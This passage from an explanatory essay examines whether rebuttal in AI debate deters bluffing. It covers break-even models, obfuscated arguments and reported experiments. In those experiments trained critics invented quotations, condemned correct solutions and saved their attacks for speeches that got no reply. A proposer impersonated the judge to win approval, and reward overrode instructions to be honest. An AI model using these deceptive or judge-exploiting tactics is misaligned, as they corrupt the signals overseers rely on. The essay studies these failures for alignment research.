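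## When rebuttal makes a false bold claim fail

The scoring rule determines how much a successful bluff earns, but the opponent affects how often a bluff succeeds. In a zero-sum debate, Alice gains whatever Bob loses when she exposes his bluff, so training should teach her to look for bluffs. This is the main reply to the worry about gambling, and it depends on the hope that lies are harder to tell than to refute.

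Alice doesn't have to expose every bluff to deter Bob. Suppose Bob's reward is the judge's final probability for his side. A careful speech earns him 0.30. A bluff earns 0.70 if it survives Alice's reply and 0.05 if she exposes it. If it survives with probability *q*, it earns 0.70*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) on average. This is more than 0.30 only if

*q* > (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) ≈ 0.38.

Alice therefore has to expose about 62 per cent of these bluffs to make them unprofitable. Bluffs that survive at exactly the break-even rate are a pure gamble, because the average verdict stays at 0.30. They become judge exploitation when they survive more often and raise that average.

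The break-even rate depends on how well Bob would do without bluffing. The table keeps the bluff's two possible rewards at 0.70 and 0.05.

| Reward for a careful speech | Bluffing pays if it survives more than | Share of bluffs Alice must expose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.30 | 38% | 62% |
| 0.20 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 8% | 92% |

So even with a linear reward, a debater in a hopeless position has more reason to bluff than one in a close debate. In practice, the difference may be smaller, because a judge who strongly favours Alice may also be slower to believe Bob's bluff.

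Punishing exposed bluffs more harshly achieves little under this reward, because they already earn Bob only 0.05. Reducing that to 0 would raise the break-even rate only from 38 to 43 per cent. Scepticism towards unchallenged claims works better. If the judge gave an unexposed but unsupported claim 0.45 instead of 0.70, the bluff would have to survive more than 62 per cent of the time to break even.

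To expose a bluff, Alice has to notice that the claim is false, get a turn to say so and convince the judge. If she notices 80 per cent of Bob's bluffs, the judge must accept about 77 per cent of her objections before Bob is better off not bluffing. If she notices only 60 per cent, he is better off bluffing even if the judge accepts every correct objection.

### A model in which debaters can expose every lie

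Kovařík and Carey study the best case for rebuttal. In the simplest version of their model, a list of features describes the world, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know all the features. Each gives an answer, then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. The judge updates its estimate correctly on each feature, but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about features, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it and penalize the liar.

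Alice's payoff is the distance between Bob's answer and the judge's final estimate, minus the distance between her own answer and that estimate. If Alice answers 0.8, Bob answers 0.3 and the judge's final estimate is 0.7, Alice gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and Bob gets −0.3.

This payoff is linear when the estimate lies between the two answers and flat outside that range. A gamble that stays within the range doesn't change the average payoff. If the judge is heading for 0.3, Alice already has the worst possible payoff, −0.5. A move that could take the judge to 0.1 or 0.5 with equal chances would raise her average payoff to −0.3. The flat part disappears if the answers are 0 and 1, as in a yes-or-no question.

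A debate ends with the correct answer if that answer depends on no more than *N* features, because either debater can then reveal them all without the other's help. If it depends on *N* + 1 features, the debate can end with the largest possible error. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which debate does especially badly, even though neither debater says anything false.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a plan works only if ten conditions all hold, and the judge at first gives each a 50 per cent chance. All ten do hold, and Alice has confirmed six. The judge still gives the plan only a 6 per cent chance of working, because four conditions remain unconfirmed. Bob can keep the estimate low just by spending his turns on irrelevant facts.

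On other questions, a debater can stall. Bob might point to an unlikely problem that would ruin Alice's case if an equally unlikely fact didn't cancel it out. Before he speaks, the two possibilities balance and the judge ignores both. Once he reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to zero, and Alice has to use a turn to reveal the canceling fact. If each problem takes her several turns to explain away, Bob can use up the debate with a few accurate but misleading points.

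In the third kind, the judge may stay undecided or change sides with every speech. Suppose the answer flips each time a debater reveals another rare event, and the judge always assumes that no more will follow. The judge then confidently agrees with whoever spoke last. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for this by reversing the order of speakers. If the order alone moves the judge's final estimate from 0.3 to 0.7 when both sides argue as well as possible, the debate can produce an answer wrong by at least 0.2.

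Order makes no difference when the features are independent pieces of evidence, because their effects on the log-odds add up. The judge can then also tell when a debater can no longer recover. Suppose Bob presents his strongest evidence first, his latest point moved the log-odds by 0.5, and he has three turns left. He can gain at most 1.5, so if he is further behind than that, the judge can stop the debate without changing who wins. Stopping early could keep the loser from trying something desperate. But it works only if Bob can't lie, since he could give an invented fact any strength he liked.

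The debaters in this model gain nothing from gambling, because they know everything and argue perfectly. Kovařík and Carey expect losing players to complicate a debate, making its outcome more variable, only when debaters make mistakes. They suggest modelling unequal debaters by running the same program with different amounts of computation. Researchers could also use this setup to test whether the weaker copy complicates its debates when it is losing.

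### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

The model assumes that a debater can always point to the opponent's lie. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that this assumption failed when people debated physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", a long chain of steps with a few errors that ruin it, where neither debater knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

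Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can choose some number *X* and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. They don't expect this example to fool a judge in practice, because the honest side could explain that proving a number composite is much easier than factoring it. In their physics debates, they found no such way to tell the two sides' arguments apart.

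They also give a recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks a related statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. The debater can split each of them in the same way, which gives four steps, one of them false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 steps, and each has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being the false one.

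An opponent who can check 30 of these steps finds the error only 3 per cent of the time. For the bluff to survive only 38 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, the opponent would have to check about 630. With that much time, as Barnes and Christiano note, the debaters could write out their whole arguments and a model could check every step, so no debate would be needed.

The judge can't distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. Two honest arguments about the physics problems each had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument must contain an error somewhere, which is what an honest opponent says about an obfuscated one. In these examples, the debaters' largest disagreement about any single final step was between roughly 100 and 96 per cent, and the judge often had to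 be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater.

Rebuttal works better against arguments whose conclusions can be wrong only if many of their steps are false. If at least a tenth of the steps in a wrong argument must be false, an opponent who checks 20 steps at random finds a false one about 88 per cent of the time.

An obfuscated argument is a bluff, but it need not sound bold, because each step is plausible and the debater can state it modestly. It also need not be a gamble, because if it almost always survives rebuttal, the debater can rely on it whether ahead or behind. Barnes and Christiano are less sure how useful the method is in free-form debates, where dishonest debaters can also use ambiguity, change the subject or deliberately misinterpret the opponent.

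Rebuttal also works poorly against small overstatements. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. Alice says 98 per cent and Bob says 99.99 per cent. If the judge checks the claim and picks whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, Bob wins 98 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score the debaters' stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule and train for the average score, not for wins. With a logarithmic score, Bob gains 0.02 points on Alice when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, so he does worse on average. This requires no skill from Alice, but the judge must eventually be able to settle the claim.

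### Early tests with quotations from stories

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether more persuasive debaters help the correct answer or the wrong one win. Like Michael and colleagues, they used short stories that the judge could not read. One model defended the correct answer and another defended a wrong one over three rounds. A tool checked every quotation against the story and marked whether it was genuine. Rather than train the debaters, the researchers had each model write up to 16 versions of a speech, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge.

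| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% correct | 54% correct | 76% correct |
| People | 60% correct | 78% correct | 88% correct |

In a tournament of 20 debaters, each debater was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer, and the advantage grew with its overall skill. But the more persuasive consultants became, the less accurate the judge was. This is good evidence that an opponent protects the judge from persuasive falsehoods, at least when the answer is in a text that both sides can quote. It does not show that the opponent's replies provide the protection, because the judge also saw evidence for both answers, and the tool exposed invented quotations without the opponent's help.

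Arnesen and colleagues separated these effects after training a small Llama 3 model by self-play on the same kind of stories. Training the debaters made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate. The debaters also quoted 96 per cent more words from the stories than before. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge quoted 70 per cent less, although this estimate is uncertain, and almost all the quotations in their second speeches repeated those in their first.

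The debaters' new habits also worked on a judge they had not trained with. Across stages of training, their success with the original judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants, who had no opponent, seem to have learned more tricks that worked on only one judge, but there was still little sign that rebuttals kept debaters from learning such tricks.

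| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's speeches | 68% |
| Consultants for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Consultants for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could reply | 77% |

Most of the gain came from reading both sides. Reading two opposing consultants' speeches together was almost as useful as reading a debate, even though the consultants never saw each other's speeches. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were also as accurate as two-round debates.

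One transcript suggests a reason. The question was whether a family was travelling as missionaries or to make money. In their second speeches, both debaters said that the other's case was "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. Either side can make this objection regardless of which answer is correct, so a judge who hasn't read the story learns little from it. The result is weak evidence about current debaters, since larger models may write better replies, but it is a reason not to credit rebuttal with every improvement that debate brings.

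### Adding a critic without training it

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested replies more directly, using newer models and open-ended problems. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a weaker Qwen model. The 28 problems included programming tasks, visual puzzles and proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. For each problem, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This let them imitate training of the proposer, the critic or both by selecting the replies that the judge favoured most.

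When programming solutions were chosen by the judge's opinion alone, the proposer won more often but was right less often, which is judge exploitation. Adding an ordinary critique, not selected for persuasiveness, removed the problem. Giving the proposer a rebuttal also improved accuracy on the programming tasks and the puzzles. Letting the proposer think longer instead, to match the length of a debate, did not help as much on these tasks.

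Choosing the most effective critiques made no clear difference to how often the proposer was right. In a follow-up analysis, a larger sample of critiques helped mostly because averaging over them better showed how each solution stood up to typical criticism. Picking the most damaging critiques added little, except on programming tasks with a rebuttal. A stronger critic could still have an effect, because the estimates became noisier as the researchers selected critiques more strictly.

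On the Lean proofs, the proposer won more often with the rebuttal, but its accuracy fell. The prompts forbade both sides from conceding, so proposers defended wrong proofs as firmly as right ones. Rebuttal can therefore help a false claim win instead of exposing it, if the side making the claim speaks last and the judge can't tell a good defence from a bad one.

Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming problems, where they could work out a specific input that made the solution fail. One wrong solution used a guessed formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped tree. A weak critic tried a few small cases, found no mismatch, and left the judge 59 per cent confident in the solution. A stronger critic said that for two arms of length 1 the correct answer was 4 but the formula gave 6, and the judge's confidence fell to 0.

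The correct answer in that case is 5, because the walk reaches one end in one step and then needs four more on average to reach the other. The stronger critic was right that the formula failed, but wrong about the number that persuaded the judge. The weaker critic had tried the same case, miscalculated the answer as 6, and concluded that the formula passed. A precise counterexample can win a debate before anyone has checked it, so a debater could also use one to bluff.

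The critics had no private space for reasoning, and some raised and withdrew several objections before finding a real error. Arcadia Alignment observed that by then the judge was suspicious of the valid objection too. Selecting among replies to a single problem also can't show whether a model would learn to bluff across many problems, as it might in training.

### Whether models argue worse for what they don't believe

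A bluff would be easier to defeat if models argued less persuasively for claims they didn't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested this with moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. The researchers asked four models about 300 questions, repeated and reworded each one, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated both sides, with a weaker model as judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given before the debate.

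This supports the hope that lying is harder, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. In about 85 per cent of its verdicts, the judge favoured the same side of a question whoever argued for it. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, which is likely for models trained on similar text, the debaters would win more often when defending those opinions, even if they argued equally well for both sides.

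In a separate rating, however, GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that a model had written for and against its own view, without knowing which was which. GPT-5 more often rated the argument against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. So a judge can't assume that a model will argue badly for a claim it doesn't believe.

The same study compared debates where both sides wrote simultaneously with debates where they took turns. When they took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage in five of the six model pairings. By the test Kovařík and Carey propose, this is a sign that the verdicts in such debates may not track the truth, although the study's questions had no correct answers to check the verdicts against.

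### Human judges and weaker models

Rebuttal also depends on a judge who changes their mind for good reasons. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models as judges of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger flight. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three short speeches. The judges chose between the statements before and after the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief about the general topic.

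| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for human judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are unlikely to be due to chance, but the others could be. Consultancy did not help human judges, whose accuracy went from 51 to 49 per cent. So an opponent seems to help them, but they still chose the false statement 42 per cent of the time after a full debate.

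The comparison doesn't show that people are better judges than models. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so a debate was less likely to raise their accuracy and more likely to lower it. Except for the small open models, they also ended with higher accuracy than people. Gemma's result is the most worrying for debate training, because a judge that starts with some knowledge and ends up guessing rewards the liar about half the time.

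When the researchers told model judges to hold a false belief but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, the results varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4 to 20 per cent correct, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17 to 6. The two instructions may have conflicted, so the numbers partly measure how each model interpreted its prompt.

Discussion among several model judges did not consistently protect against false claims either. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the correct view gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while one with the wrong view gave it up 18 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up wrong views more often than correct ones. Carro and colleagues say the first result may challenge the idea that lies are harder to tell than to refute. But the judges had no reward for exposing each other's errors, so their discussion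 tests that idea less directly than a debate would.

### What makes a reply effective

These experiments measured how often the judge or the proposer was right, not how often a particular false claim survived. So they can't show whether trained opponents expose more than 62 per cent of bluffs, or any other break-even share, but they do suggest where opponents are likely to expose a high share.

The opponent must be able to locate the error and turn it into something the judge can check easily. This could be a quotation, if a tool compares it with the text, or an input that makes a program fail, if the judge can run the program and knows the right output. The judge has nothing to check if the opponent only makes a vague charge of misinterpretation or warns, even correctly, that one of a thousand steps is probably wrong.

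The judge must also accept correct objections more often than false ones. Suppose Alice objects to every bold claim Bob makes, and the judge accepts 80 per cent of her correct objections. With the rewards used earlier, a false bold claim then earns Bob 0.18 on average, less than the 0.30 for a careful speech. If the judge also accepts 80 per cent of her false objections, a true bold claim earns 0.18 too, so Bob learns to avoid both. If the judge accepts only 20 per cent of her false objections, a true bold claim earns 0.57, and Bob has reason to make it. Rebuttal therefore works less well when a critic can win with invented objections, as some trained critics have, even if the critic also catches every lie.

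Finally, the opponent needs enough turns after the claim to answer it. If every claim got an answer, an opponent who exposes nine bluffs in ten would deter Bob from bluffing in all but the most hopeless debates. But if Bob can save a bluff for a speech that gets no reply, the judge has to catch it without the opponent's help.

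## What critics learned when trained to win against weaker judges

In 2026, two teams trained debaters by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and shifts towards whatever earns the most reward. In both experiments, solutions became more accurate while critics learned tricks that worked on the judge. A team in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, trained the open-weight model Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, and the critic learned to save its attack for a closing speech that nobody could reply to. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a stronger model and harder problems.

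### Critics that condemned correct solutions

The MATS team used the harder problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. One copy of Qwen proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a judge decided whether the solution was valid. The judge was either another copy of Qwen or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In a longer version, the proposer answered the critique and the critic replied before the judge decided. For comparison, the team trained one proposer with no critic and another that was rewarded for correct answers instead of the judge's approval.

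Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems. The training algorithm compared each proposer's reward with the average reward of the eight proposers on the same problem, and did the same for the critics. Replies that earned more than the average became more likely. A run of 100 steps cost about $250.

Every proposer became more accurate on new problems. With Llama as the judge, proposers that trained against a critic did better than the one that trained alone, but worse than the one that trained on correct answers. With Qwen as the judge, the methods gave similar results. Qwen already distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly when training began, so a critic could do little to improve its judgments.

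The judges' verdicts became less reliable, however. In the longer debates, Llama's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with Qwen as the judge, but more slowly and less severely. The critics had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, such as saying it "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". In the longer debates, the critic learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then call it "INCORRECT" in its closing speech, after the proposer's only reply. The debaters' instructions included a note about seeking the truth, but it evidently did not prevent this.

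Proposers can improve even while the judge rejects most of their correct solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 30 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and half of the eight solutions to a problem are correct. The average reward is then 0.20, and correct solutions receive 0.10 more than that on average, while wrong ones receive 0.10 less. These differences would be the same if the judge accepted 90 and 70 per cent. A critic that lowers both acceptance rates by the same amount therefore doesn't stop the proposer from learning, although it makes the verdicts useless to anyone relying on them. The proposer stops learning when the judge rejects correct and wrong solutions equally often.

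The evidence that the critic helped the proposer is weak. The main results come from a single run of each method, and the team spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the proposer without a critic. The team also did not test whether an untrained critic would have helped as much. The evidence about how the critics behaved is stronger, because they acted similarly with both judges. The team attributes this behaviour to the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and always let it speak last.

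Kenton and colleagues think the problems were also too easy for Qwen, which led the MATS team to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly 500 words. Easy problems leave a critic with few real errors to find, so it starts most debates at a disadvantage.

### Training with and without a critic at DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 66 per cent of the problems alone. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

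Alice's reward was the share of eight votes in her favour, and Bob, the critic, got the remaining share. Averaging the votes gives the training algorithm more information than a single verdict, since Bob gets some reward even when he wins only a minority of them. The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The limit also applied to Alice's rebuttals, but not to her original solution or to either player's private reasoning.

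| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Alice against a critic | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. This improvement is only 2 percentage points, but Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate's peak is really higher. They acknowledge that this estimate is too high because they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent.

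The larger benefit of training with a critic was that Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak. When she trained alone, her accuracy fell after the peak while her reward kept rising. On a task with no known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training her alone, so a method that holds its gains is much safer. Training with a critic was slower, though, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and used only half of the training data for Alice's solutions.

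The judge's reliability followed the same pattern. It fell steadily when Alice trained alone, but remained stable for much longer with a critic. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability by the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Accuracy can mislead, because a judge that accepted everything would be right 75 per cent of the time if Alice solved 75 per cent of the problems.

When Alice trained alone, she learned to mislead the judge by writing comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't taking part, as if they had already approved her work. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30 per cent complete, and almost all did by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

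In one problem, nine letters arrive one at a time on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary always types the top letter, and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch. Alice assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the others. The judge accepted Alice's solution, which includes the remarks "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win" and repeats "To be rewarded" near the end.

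Kenton and colleagues tried two other ways to stop this without a critic. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, and in the other, Alice had to write short numbered steps. Both did worse than ordinary training on the judge's verdicts. In preliminary experiments, debates that allowed draws and debates against a critic that did not learn were no better than training Alice alone.

The last result seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic gives most of the benefit, but the methods differ. Arcadia Alignment selected the best of a fixed set of solutions to each problem, while DeepMind kept training Alice over many problems, which gave her far more opportunity to learn what a fixed critic misses.

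### How the critic behaved under different conditions

Alice stopped impersonating the judge when a critic was present, but she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob's behaviour depended on how much he could write and how carefully the judge could check what he wrote.

| Judge and rules | What Bob learned to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard judge, short critiques | Point out skipped steps and quibble about wording | Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak |
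| Standard judge, limit of 150 words | The same, but with bold type and more forceful language | Bob sometimes dominated, but Alice's accuracy remained stable |
| Standard judge, no word limit | Write very long critiques | Bob won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed |
| Weakened judge, no rebuttal | Invent quotations and falsely accuse Alice of misreading the problem | The judge often believed him, but did better than with no critic |
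| Weakened judge, with a rebuttal | Much the same | The judge focused more on the mathematics and accuracy improved |

Many of the critiques aimed at the standard judge were true. Bob might notice that Alice had skipped a step, but the judge had to decide only whether her final answer was correct. A solution with a gap can still have the right answer, and the judge often had to solve the problem to tell whether it did. Bob exploits the judge without bluffing if he wins votes against a correct answer by pointing out a real but harmless gap. His quibbles, such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers, sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

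In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues describe the critic's "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge", including capital letters and demands that it reject Alice's solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They believe critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. The word limit worked, but it also makes subtle errors harder to explain.

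To weaken the judge, the researchers turned off its reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. It could then barely solve the problems alone, and Bob came to rely mainly on what Kenton and colleagues call "audacious bluffs". He invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. His valid critiques mostly caught copying mistakes. The bluffs were easy to check because the judge had both the problem and Alice's solution. They worked because the judge didn't look carefully enough, even though its prompt warned that Bob was told to find flaws in correct solutions too.

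Letting Alice reply made this judge more reliable and brought her accuracy close to what she achieved under the standard judge without a rebuttal. A rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge. Alice's rebuttals were not always well argued, since she also learned to use capitals and accuse Bob of bad conduct. Bob kept bluffing despite her replies, as the earlier break-even calculation predicts for a critic of a correct solution, who has little to lose.

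A very weak judge may not benefit from debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate did better than consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. However, they did not train the debaters, and DeepMind's weakened judge was apparently still good enough to benefit.

### What the published debates show

Kenton and colleagues print five sample debates and solutions in full. In one, Bob finds a real error within a 100-word limit. The problem gives two sums that add up to 8 and asks for their smallest possible product. Alice finds a lower bound for one of the sums, assumes the sum can reach it, and gets a product of about 15.86. Bob correctly says that no suitable numbers reach that bound, and the judge works through the algebra and agrees. The actual minimum is about 15.97, so the error changed the answer by less than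 1 per cent.

In another debate, Alice correctly finds the two values of *x* that make three logarithms a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one times a fixed number. Bob claims that she contradicted herself when she checked the case where the first term is zero. She didn't, and the judge rejects the objection after checking her work. Bob misses a better quibble, which is that one of Alice's values gives the sequence −2, 0, 0, and some textbooks don't allow zeros in a geometric sequence.

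Bob uses almost the same wording in both debates. Each time, he declares Alice wrong and announces a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from his prompt. His certainty therefore doesn't help the judge tell the real error from the invented one.

The third critique comes from a debate with the weakened judge and a rebuttal. Bob asks the judge to look carefully at a derivative in Alice's solution but doesn't say what is wrong with it. Kenton and colleagues call this a vague bluff, although Bob makes no false claim. In one of their prompts, they tell Bob to do this when he can't find an error. Alice calls the criticism "baseless", and the judge agrees with her.

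None of the printed debates contains an invented quotation or a successful bluff by Bob. The only source for either is the researchers' summary, which came partly from automated analysis and gives no rates.

### When the reward overrides the instructions

Most of the debates used a prompt that described Bob as an "Honest Broker" and included the line "Your primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost." He was supposed to concede if Alice was correct. He often did early in training, but rarely by the end. A second prompt, with instructions to make the strongest possible case against Alice, led to the same behaviour because the reward was the same.

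The reward could also override an instruction to deceive. In one experiment, the researchers told Alice to give a wrong answer and make it convincing. At first she tried, sometimes clumsily, writing in one solution, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, apparently because right answers won the judge's votes more easily. Her peak accuracy was about the same as usual.

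Telling Bob to mislead the weakened judge had a more lasting effect. He invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and training did not correct this because the judge kept believing him. The judge became less reliable than in ordinary debates, but Alice improved about as much as she did in those. The same reward trained Alice to stop following an instruction to deceive and Bob to stop following one to be honest.

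To test whether Bob could be a better critic, the researchers trained him on solutions from a fixed model and used the correct answers to set his reward. In one version, he only had to say whether a solution was correct, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, he was rewarded for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether by defending the solution or attacking it, and he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy for him to learn from.

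This makes it less likely that all of Bob's false objections were sincere mistakes, because the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions. But it learned this with a different reward, so we can't infer what Bob believed during an ordinary debate. The result also suggests why a critic might bluff even when there is a real error, since learning a phrase that sways the judge may be easier than making the judge understand a subtle mistake.

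### How an occasional bluff becomes a habit

Training can turn occasional, even clumsy, bluffing into a habit if the model earns slightly more reward when it bluffs. Some models already bluff before any debate training. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, a critic instructed never to concede could not find an input that broke a program. It presented a "Concrete failing case" anyway, then worked through it and found that the program gave the right answer.

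Suppose Alice's solution is correct and the training algorithm samples eight critiques from Bob. Seven are honest and win no votes. The eighth invents an error and wins two of eight votes, so it earns a reward of 0.25. The average reward is about 0.03, so the bluff scores 0.22 above average and each honest critique scores 0.03 below. An algorithm like the MATS team's will then make the bluff more likely, even though Bob lost that vote six to two.

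If Bob had needed a majority, all eight critiques would have earned nothing and the algorithm would have had no reason to prefer the bluff. Averaging votes removes the incentive to gamble, but it also rewards tricks that win only some of the votes. Bob's quibbles before the standard judge, which won a few votes but rarely a majority, fit this pattern.

The advantage can be small. In a simple model of training, each step multiplies the odds of bluffing by

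e^(ηΔ),

where Δ is how much more a bluff earns on average than an honest critique and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose Bob bluffs 2 per cent of the time at first, Δ is 0.1 and η is 1. He will bluff half the time after about 39 steps and 95 per cent of the time after about 68. If Δ is only 0.05, this takes twice as long, but he ends up with the same habit. Alice or the judge can prevent it only by making bluffs earn no more than honest critiques.

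Some tricks also have the advantage of working on many problems. Bob can accuse Alice of misreading any problem, but he has to find a real error separately in each solution. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems, the ones trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap in reward was smaller for a model trained on the judge's votes. The researchers suggest that the judge makes similar errors across problems, so a model that learns to exploit them on a few problems can exploit them on the rest.

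A bluff could in principle stop working as Alice learns. To test whether the players kept adapting to each other, Kenton and colleagues matched Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of their opponents. In the run they examined, with the standard judge, Bob improved for roughly the first 25 per cent of training and Alice for about the first 40 per cent. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of a cycle between honesty and lying. Bob's habits therefore seem to have settled by the end of the run.

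The researchers accept a critic that lies because they plan to keep only Alice's first response after training. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They care whether his attacks force Alice to produce better solutions. But Alice and Bob are the same model, so deception learned as Bob could affect its other work. The experiments measured accuracy on mathematics problems and did not test whether the model became more deceptive in other tasks.

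Bob learns to bluff because his reward depends on what the judge believes. In *RLAC* (2025), a method for training models to write free-form text, the critic instead names one likely error in the text, and an outside tool checks it. The critic earns 1 if the tool confirms the error and 0 otherwise, so a false accusation earns nothing, however convincing it sounds. This only works when a tool can check for the errors, which isn't possible for many of the tasks debate is intended for.

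### Do critics bluff more when they are behind?

Neither team reports how often critics bluffed when ahead and when behind. The MATS team measured how often judges rejected correct solutions, which shows whether the critics' tactics worked but not when they used them. Kenton and colleagues give a rate of deceptive behaviour only for Alice's impersonations, when she had no opponent.

The reported results look more like judge exploitation than gambling, because the MATS critics made the judge reject correct solutions more and more often. The critics also condemned every solution, not only those the judge was likely to accept. Bob's reward at DeepMind was his average share of the votes, so he had nothing to gain from a bluff that only made the votes less predictable.

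Two findings could still point to risk-shifting, but each has another possible explanation. Bob, the critic at DeepMind, stopped conceding, and a critic has most reason to concede when the solution is correct, because it is then losing. But a critic that bluffs in every position would also stop conceding. The MATS critic attacked late, as a losing player might with one last chance, but any critic benefits from attacking when nobody can reply.

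A rise in Bob's total number of bluffs would not show that his behaviour had changed, because he falls behind more often as Alice gets more solutions right. Suppose he bluffs against 80 per cent of correct solutions and 20 per cent of wrong ones throughout training. If Alice's accuracy rises from 65 to 75 per cent, his overall bluffing rate rises from 59 to 65 per cent.

The researchers could learn more from the debates they already have if they first measured how the judge votes on Alice's solution without Bob's critique. They would need more than eight votes, since an estimate based on eight is typically off by about 11 percentage points when the true share is 90 per cent. With 64 votes, the typical error is about 4 points. The judge never changes during training, so the measurements would be comparable across all stages.

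Next, they would have to identify the bluffs. Any critique that claims an error in a correct solution is a candidate. Bob's private reasoning may show whether he believed the claim, but a model doesn't always write down what determines its answer. So the researchers could also ask the same version of the model whether the solution is correct when it has nothing to gain.

They should then compare only debates in which Alice is right. Bob never has a wrong answer to expose in these, so any difference in bluffing can't come from having more real errors to report. For each debate, they could estimate

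log-odds of a bluff = *a* + *b*·*L* + *c*·*t* + *d*·*L*·*t*,

where *L* is Alice's share of the votes before the critique and *t* is the stage of training. A positive *c* means that bluffing becomes more common when *L* is zero, and a positive *d* means that it grows faster when Bob is further behind. Risk-shifting that Bob learned in training would make *d* positive, while a habit of bluffing in every position would leave it close to zero.

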